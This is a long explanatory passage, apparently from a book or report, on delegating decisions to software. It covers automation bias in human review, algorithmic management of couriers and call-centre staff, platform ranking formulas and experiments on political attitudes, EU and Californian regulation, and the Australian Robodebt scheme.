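Suppose 5% of 1,000 decisions are wrong (e), reviewers check 20% of all decisions (r), and they catch 50% of the errors they check (d). Of the 50 errors, reviewers check ten and catch five, so 45 remain. If they checked every decision and still caught half of the errors, 25 would remain. The formula assumes that reviewers choose cases without knowing where the errors are, and they would catch more if they could pick out the doubtful cases.

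Approving a decision without reading it adds nothing to r, even if an organisation requires a person to approve all 1,000 decisions, as laws on human review sometimes do. Impatience and falling attention reduce r, and loss of skill reduces d, but neither change appears in a record of how many decisions a person approved.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. In practice they do. In the example, reviewers look at 190 correct decisions as well as ten wrong ones. If they wrongly overturn just five of the 190, or 2.6%, the review achieves nothing. If f is the share of reviewed correct decisions that reviewers overturn, the full error rate is

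e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rf

The more accurate the system is, the more f matters, because there are more correct decisions to spoil.

If we treat the doctors who used CORA as reviewers of its answers, r is 100%. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors gave the right answer in 31 of these, so d was about 34%. But they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so f was about 10%. In total, the doctors made 128 errors, compared with CORA's 92. CORA improved the doctors' results, but they would have done better still by copying it every time, which would have raised their accuracy from 82.6% to 87.5%.

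These results don't justify telling a hospital's doctors to copy the machine. The questions were exam-style, and a doctor with a patient in the room knows things that the system does not. Copying would also have let through the 31 errors that the doctors caught, and some errors do much more harm than others. But a hospital that looked only at average accuracy could reasonably encourage its doctors to defer. Its figures would improve, and nobody could tell from them that the doctors were losing the ability to catch the remaining mistakes.

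These studies are evidence that people with a usually reliable system often check it less and fail to correct it when it is wrong. Over time, they may lose the skill to take the task back, which would leave them with the right to control the system but less ability to do so. The studies cannot show that the machine has goals of its own. The aid in Skitka's simulator only displayed messages, some of them wrong, and students followed most of the wrong ones.

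## Work directed by software

Skitka's students could ignore the automated aid and risk only a bad result in a simulator. A courier who ignores a dispatch app may lose the evening's pay, so he follows it to avoid being penalised by the company, and it hardly matters whether he trusts the app's judgement.

Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish introduced the term algorithmic management in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They used it to mean software that takes over a manager's tasks and the company arrangements that support it. For the drivers, the software assigned rides, set prices and evaluated performance.

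*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers control workers, divides the manager's job into six functions. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and recommending what to do next. They evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. Assigning a job is mostly restriction, because the worker sees only the job the software picked. Human supervisors have always done all of this, but software lets a company do it continuously for thousands of people with very few supervisors.

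### One courier's evening

Suppose a courier delivers restaurant meals by bicycle for a platform that pays him €5 per delivery. The app offers him one order at a time, showing the restaurant, the fee and a countdown. He can't see which other orders were available, or whether the app chose him because he was closest or because he rarely says no.

Between orders, a food delivery app recommends that a courier move to the station district, where it predicts more orders. He is free to stay. The advice may be good for him, but it may mainly benefit customers, who get their food faster when a dozen couriers are already waiting outside the restaurants.

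The app records a delivery rider's position and the time of each step. One kitchen is ten minutes late with a curry, and unless the software separates waiting from riding, his record shows a slow delivery. The customer gives him three stars. He can see his average rating, but not how much it affects the orders he gets.

By half past ten he has made nine deliveries and spent 40% of his time waiting. Gig workers described waiting for 30% to 50% of their time in Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a call for stronger protections. He has earned €45, which is nearly €14 for each hour he spent delivering but only about €8 for each hour he was out, before he pays for his bicycle and phone.

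The platform has also promised him a €15 bonus if he makes ten deliveries by eleven. The tenth delivery is worth €20 to him, four times as much as any of the others. If the app now offers him an order across a fast, wet road, he has a strong reason to accept it. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe orders.

A courier can refuse a job, but some platforms impose a temporary "log off" penalty on drivers who break their rules on accepting and cancelling jobs, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Report proposes new rights to protect workers from ‘unfair, unaccountable and uncaring’*. A courier who needs the next job to pay rent is less free to refuse than one with savings.

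The next morning he can't log on. The software has flagged a gap in his location data as possible fraud, but the gap came from riding through a long underpass. He fills in a form and waits. The company and the law where he lives determine whether anyone reads it and whether that person can restore his account.

The software sent this courier across that road without anyone at the company making that decision. People at the company did choose the software's target, perhaps delivery within 35 minutes at the lowest possible cost, and they chose to pay couriers by the delivery. Those two choices explain much of his waiting. Idle couriers cost the company nothing, so a target of fast, cheap deliveries doesn't limit how many of them wait. If the company had to pay them by the hour, the same software with the same target would keep fewer of them waiting.

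### How many workplaces use it

Most people whose work is directed by software have jobs outside food delivery. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of its member countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

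These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that draws up a rota or only records working hours, with or without AI. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, which is a better sign of how extensively American firms use such software.

Firms outside the United States used software more often to hand out work than to judge it. In the four European countries, 69% of firms used tools to instruct workers, but only 35% used them to evaluate workers. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to penalize poor performance and 23% to reward good performance. The courier's suspended account is therefore not typical of ordinary firms so far.

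According to OhmyNews, *Cogs in the Machine*, a September 2026 report by the Centre for Future Work, an Australian research institute, warns that workers could lose the ability to make their own judgements and control their own work as AI takes over hiring, supervision, evaluation and discipline. This extends Bainbridge's worry about plant operators to all other workers, such as a warehouse worker who follows a handheld device from shelf to shelf and never learns where anything is.

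### What it does to workers, and what firms gain

The worst figures on pay and safety come from delivery work. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026 by French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde. The couriers worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In a study by the Technical University of Dresden, delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five a year during their first year on the job.

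These numbers show that the work is badly paid and dangerous, but they don't show how much of that is due to the software. A human dispatcher who paid the same fee per delivery might leave couriers just as poor. The gap between new and experienced riders suggests that inexperience causes many of the accidents, although riders who crash a lot may also quit before they gain experience. To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would need to compare similar couriers with and without it.

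Evidence on autonomy and stress comes mostly from surveys of workers. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites Eurofound research in which more than 40% of platform workers reported invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and gamification (making work resemble a game with points and prizes). In a poll of 1,507 workers in New South Wales, reported in HRD's *‘Threat has already arrived’*, 30% said automated systems had led to targets that felt unrealistic or unfair. Trade unions are campaigning on these results. Workers can't always tell whether a harsh target came from a program or from a manager who blames the program.

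Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers and on interviews with union representatives. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, but AI can now go through all of them, usually with sentiment analysis, which tries to detect emotion in speech. The representatives said that the resulting scores can affect up to 40% of an agent's variable pay.

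In principle, scoring every call is fairer than scoring a few, because an agent's score no longer depends on whether a supervisor happens to pick their worst call of the week. It also makes it easier to find out what training people need. But some agents' scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived, and many of the representatives suspected that it marked people down for their accents. Scoring more calls would not correct such a bias, because the bias would affect every call.

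Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This doesn't prove that the right to challenge caused the difference, since employers who offer it may treat people better in other ways. Many managers also seemed to understand the algorithms only to a limited extent, which makes it hard for them to correct a score with any confidence.

Managers mostly like these tools. In the OECD survey, 60% said the software improved the quality of their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. Workers may also benefit if decisions become more consistent. American managers tended to think the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

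Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. These answers are stronger evidence than similar complaints from workers would be, because managers have less reason to exaggerate the problem.

Software that directs work can also have physical benefits. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, which introduces an EU survey of 70,316 people, says that case studies often find fewer physical risks but more psychological ones. A program that plans a warehouse route may save a worker from carrying heavy boxes further than necessary, but also remove the few minutes she used to rest. A union said in Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* that some employees at one Australian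 distribution centre with productivity monitoring had panic attacks before going in to work.

### Is a reverse centaur serving the machine?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, has popularised the term "reverse centaur" for workers in the courier's position. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) describes a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a strong and tireless body. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine that is in charge. He wanted to explain why some people love working with AI and others find it a misery.

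Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* recounts how Doctorow contrasts himself with the driver of an Amazon delivery van. His own car warns him when he drifts out of his lane, and he likes this feature. AI cameras watch the van driver all day, and Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* describes the driver as essentially a peripheral to the van. The technology in the two vehicles may be quite similar, but Doctorow can switch his off whenever he wants, and nobody will discipline him over what it records.

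The software that directs Amazon's drivers is how the company gives its orders. If Amazon wanted its drivers to take a 20-minute break every two hours, it could put the breaks into the schedule, and the software would enforce them as strictly as it now enforces deliveries. The image of a machine's head on a human body is therefore misleading if taken literally, because it implies that the machine decides what the work is for.

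Doctorow seems to agree. His thesis, quoted by Blodgett (2026) in *The Reverse Centaur*, is that people create and fund these tools "for the express purpose of creating reverse-centaurs". That purpose belongs to investors and employers. Blodgett, a software engineer, enjoys using tools such as Claude and Copilot when he is the head of the centaur, and happily gives them his tedious tasks. A programmer whose boss made him approve a thousand lines of AI-written code an hour could be using the same product.

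I don't think this makes the metaphor useless. A worker can tell a foreman that his child is ill, and a decent foreman will make an exception, but a handheld device can't unless somebody has programmed it to. The metaphor also fits cases where the employer no longer knows what its software is doing. Suppose a call-centre program does mark down agents with a certain accent. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted this, and the manager who cuts an agent's bonus can't explain the score. The agent then loses money for a reason that benefits nobody, including the employer. The company still has the power to take the task back, since it could replace the program tomorrow, but it can't correct a fault it hasn't noticed.

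Doctorow also argues that fears of catastrophe from far more capable AI are misplaced. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of his 2026 book on the subject, accepts his analysis of who controls AI today but rejects this claim. The review is more convincing on this point. Amazon's ability to reprogram its delivery software shows who is responsible for the drivers' conditions, but it is very little evidence about whether anyone could reprogram a system that resisted.

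### Who may dismiss a worker

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions made by software alone. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud relied on this right in a Dutch court. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. In related rulings on the same day, it ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to tell drivers more about how the companies' software made decisions about them.

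The court therefore looked at what the reviewers did, rather than whether the company had any. This is the right question given automation bias, but it is difficult for a driver to raise because the company holds the evidence.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further by banning dismissal by algorithm and making platforms explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people. Platforms may not track off-duty workers or try to predict who will join a union. Workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a person review the important ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

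The directive also creates a legal presumption that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the way the app manages people is part of the evidence, and that a contract calling the courier self-employed will count for little if the app is in effect his manager. The presumption may matter more to the courier than the rules about algorithms. If he becomes an employee with a right to the minimum wage, the company may have to pay him for time spent waiting, which would give it a reason to change what the software optimizes.

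A directive takes full effect only once member states write it into their own law, and most of them missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

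Some couriers in the other countries are more exposed than others. Spain has presumed that platform workers are employees since 2021 and Belgium since 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Malta and Cyprus also have laws on their status. According to Europinione's summary, Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the delays were not especially dramatic. She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protections for other workers. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million in such a case over an earlier directive on whistleblowers.

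California has taken a narrower approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, "not the other way around", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate its output and must tell the worker in writing that it used the system, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

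In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a program looks through timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her. This case is easy because her file records the leave. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision using the same data that the program used, so if the timecards are wrong, the reviewer may confirm the mistake. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that a score was only one consideration among several.

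Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools. That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new bill requires human review only when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee. It also bans some uses of automated systems, such as inferring an employee's race, disability or other protected status, or predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it. The review requirement would not apply to the order across the wet road, and it would not help the courier get his account back if the platform can treat him as a contractor.

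The European directive, by contrast, protects the courier, at least in countries that have adopted it, but not a call-centre agent with an ordinary employer, even if software scores every call she takes. An agent in the EU will have to wait until December 2027, when the AI Act is due to require human oversight of algorithmic management.

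## How platform rankings steer users and producers

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a platform sees. TikTok's "For You" feed, YouTube's suggestions and the main feed on X (formerly Twitter) all depend on one. A TikTok user can scroll past a video or stop watching without penalty, whereas a courier who refuses a delivery may lose money. But the user can only choose among the videos the system shows her, and each choice affects what it shows her next.

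### How a post reaches the top of the screen

A recommender system can't examine every post in detail for every user, so it first gathers a manageable number of candidates. X's system collects posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the platform for others she might react to, according to *X algorithm*, the notes that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published with the code. That search starts from millions of items, according to xAI's *Phoenix* (2026).

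The system then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. To turn these predictions into one number, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

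score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. The posts with the highest scores appear at the top.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 10. A soup recipe has a 10% chance of getting a like from a user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. A post insulting the local football club has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. The insult ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

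If a reply had a weight below 3, the recipe would rank above the insult. The insult can rank first without anyone at the company having an opinion about soup or football. Someone only has to decide to count a reply as ten likes, perhaps because people who reply tend to come back to see the answer.

Twitter's actual weights were more lopsided when it published part of its code in 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, the formula taken at face value made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to worth 75 retweets.

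X published the code for a newer system in January 2026, and Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The engineers had removed every hand-designed feature, such as a rule about what makes a post relevant. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now learns from users' past behaviour to predict what they are likely to do. But the final score is a weighted combination of these predictions, so X still has to decide how much each reaction counts.

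Finally, the system learns from how users respond to what it shows them. If a user pauses on a video of a car crash, the system predicts that she will watch similar videos and shows her more of them, which gives her more chances to pause. It gets no evidence about her interest in videos it never shows her. She might love pottery, but neither she nor the system will learn this unless it shows her a pottery video.

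### What producers learn from the score

People who make posts and videos don't see the score, but they do see their view counts. If a cook's recipes reach 300 people each and her rant about cream in carbonara reaches 30,000, she may well post another rant. Even if she doesn't, cooks who enjoy arguing will gain followers and she won't, so users will see more arguments about food without any cook changing her behaviour.

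*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reach different producers gain or lose when X ranks posts. In 2023, several hundred X users ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in their ranked feed and in a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the ranked ones. Political activists had a larger share in the ranked feeds (27.3%, against 21.5% in the chronological ones), as did entertainment accounts (51.6% against 42.4%).

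A newspaper that wanted more readers on X therefore had a reason to write more like an activist or an entertainer. These figures don't show whether any newspaper did so. Milli and colleagues point out that if producers have adapted to the ranking, the posts they changed also appear in the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds would then underestimate the ranking's effect.

### Does engagement show what people want?

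A platform could defend its ranking by saying that it gives people what they want, because they choose what to click. Milli and colleagues tested this claim with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological feed, mixed them together, and asked the user how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

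The ranked tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side, and they made readers feel worse about that side.

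Twitter's internal tests found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Users also rated its tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A person may reply to an infuriating tweet and still wish she hadn't seen it. So the defence that ranking gives users what they want works reasonably well for tweets in general, but not for political ones.

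Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the tweets the user said she wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that also confirms what they already believe. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a platform with millions might find polite tweets from the other side.

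### Experiments on political attitudes

It is harder to find out whether a feed changes what people believe. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and independent academics made the largest early attempt during the 2020 US election. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises one experiment in which the researchers moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

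Participants' political attitudes did not detectably change. Two other experiments in the project, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts, also found no effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in *Nature*, wrote that the results exposed the limits of reducing polarisation by changing the feed.

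Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the content of the feed more selectively in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about 11% of what users normally saw.

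The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added more to other users' feeds, while control groups kept their usual feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

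Each result only just reached statistical significance, and the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. But the two results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, so they support each other. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers wanted. The posts also made users angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterward.

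X might lose little by demoting hostile posts, since the researchers found no significant effect on how much people used the site. But users who were shown fewer of them reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That difference could be chance, but a company that makes money from engagement would probably want a larger test before risking over a third of its reshares.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Unlike the Meta researchers, they could also study the effect of switching the ranking on, because 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

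Switching it on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and inflation
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

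The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current news, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. The ranking had no significant effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

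Switching the ranking off had no measurable effect on people's opinions, which matches the Meta result. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. The ranked feed showed users more conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed with those of people who had not. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common among those who had switched.

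This may not be the whole explanation. People who had made the effort to choose the chronological feed may react differently from people who had accepted the default. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. A chronological feed isn't neutral, since on Facebook it contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and those changes could have had opposite effects on people. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw, which makes an effect easier to detect. But X had not made that change to its ranking, so the experiment provides less evidence about the ranking that X's users actually get.

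The studies also measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, and such a feeling may fade within hours. The Meta researchers asked about general attitudes after weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts in opinion on topics in the news, where many people have no firm view, but not in party loyalty, which may take years to change. The platforms differ too. X is unusually political, and in 2023 its ranking favoured conservative posts, so the effects found there might not appear on a platform that promotes both sides equally.

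The length of the experiments can't explain much of the difference in their results. Longer exposure should produce larger effects if people's opinions drift, but the ten-day study found an effect on feelings towards the other party and the longer ones did not.

Other researchers think users' choices matter more than the ranking. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied how Americans reach extremist channels on YouTube, and the title of their paper gives subscriptions and links from other sites as important routes. Milli and colleagues cite the paper among several studies suggesting that people often seek out extreme videos rather than reaching them through recommendations. This is a good reason to doubt that YouTube's software turns ordinary viewers into extremists.

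But a subscription is evidence of an independent choice only if the platform did not prompt it. In the X experiment, the ranking changed which accounts people followed, and a researcher who began observing a month later would have counted those follows as the users' own choices. To rule this out, the YouTube researchers would need to know how viewers first found the channels they subscribed to.

None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Journalists would not change their stories because one reader in a town got a different newspaper, but they would have to if every reader did. On X, the experiments changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, so producers had no reason to notice.

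### Who controls the feed

Users have little control over the goal of the ranking, because the company decides how much each reaction counts. They can see the posts at the top of their screens, but not the posts' scores or the posts that ranked too low for them to reach. If the company publishes its code, outsiders can see how the system works in general, but users still can't tell from the code why one post appeared above another in their own feeds.

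Most platforms give users some way to correct the feed, such as a "not interested" button, but the company decides how much that button counts. Users can take back the task of choosing what they see by switching to a feed without personalisation or leaving the platform. An EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). That could mean that the rest like the personalised feed, or that most people never change a default.

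Taking the task back also restores less control than it seems to. A user who switches X to the chronological feed still follows the accounts she followed because of the ranking, so the ranking continues to influence what she sees.

The company keeps all four powers. It sets the weights, records what every user does, can change the ranking at any time and could replace it with a chronological feed. It may not intend every effect. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. The lean may have been a side effect of rewarding engagement, but X's owner, unlike its users, can choose whether to remove it.

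The evidence that Twitter's ranking serves the company rather than the user is strongest for political tweets. Users valued these tweets less, while the ranking kept people on the platform longer, which benefits a company that sells advertising. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the feed, because people slightly preferred what the ranking gave them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users back some of this control. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, which helps users see how the ranking works. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, which helps users take back the task of choosing what they see. Users still have no right under these rules to set the ranking's goal, but the largest platforms must assess and limit the risks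 their services create, and this allows the European Commission to object to the goal a company has set.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators found that it had not analysed them properly.

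One complaint is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to how long users watch than to their express requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. As an invented example, suppose that finishing a video has a weight of 10 and pressing "not interested" has a weight of −5. A teenager has a 60% chance of finishing a weight-loss video and a 40% chance of pressing the button, so the video scores 6 − 2 = 4. A cooking video, with chances of 30% and 2%, scores 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. The algorithm shows her the weight-loss video, despite the 40% chance that she will ask not to see more like it.

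The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. In the example, dropping viewing time would set the first weight to zero, and the cooking video would win with a score of −0.1 against −2. The drawback is that TikTok would have much less information about what each user likes, because everyone watches videos but few people press buttons. The Commission also wants TikTok to make its controls easier to find and to test the algorithm regularly.

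The experiments on political attitudes provide little evidence for or against this case. Világgazdaság reports that, according to an official, the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking had no significant effect on well-being, but their participants were adults with an average age of about 50. A feed could leave the average adult's mood unchanged and still seriously harm a 15-year-old with an eating disorder.

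TikTok rejected the accusations and said several of the Commission's statements were fundamentally inaccurate. TikTok can now respond to the evidence. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Such fines have been rare. The Commission has supervised large platforms under the Act since April 2023 and has issued 20 preliminary findings, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, but it has fined only AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). AliExpress and Temu are online shops, and X was not fined for how it ranks posts. In a case that is still open, the Commission also objected to personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram in a July 2026 preliminary finding on addictive design, which MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) covered.

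Critics say the Commission is too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that its aim is to get platforms to improve, not to collect fines. This is a reasonable answer for a first case against a new kind of design, but the November finding was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and it has never fined the company. TikTok can leave the feed as it is until the Commission makes a final decision.

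## Automated decisions in public bodies and safety systems

People who dislike their TikTok feed can close the app, but they can't opt out of a government debt notice or of flight software that has started to push their aircraft's nose down. Official inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have examined in detail three cases where delegating to software caused harm, none of which involved advanced AI.

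### Robodebt

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight and reduces it for people who earn money in that fortnight. The tax office had only employers' figures, which might cover a whole year. The Department of Human Services used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year in which these figures disagreed with what people had reported. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more precise pay records.

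In 2015 the department began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that was meant to hand most of this work to software. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a powerful public inquiry) into the scheme, described how it worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The system told people to explain any discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, it divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given and calculated a debt from the result.

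Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. She owes nothing. But averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$500 in each fortnight when she was claiming. Her alleged debt is

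13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$2,275

A 10% penalty brings it to about A$2,500.

People could clear themselves with payslips if they still had them, but the scheme went back about five years and the department's own website told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaged income.

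Several people could have stopped the scheme before it started. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 their minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Senior managers cared about the number of reviews and the savings, and their briefings to the minister left out their staff's concerns.

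Outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Officials misled him about the 2014 legal advice, and he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department dealt with those cases individually and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times explains that the department never appealed these rulings, and that an appeal would have made them public.

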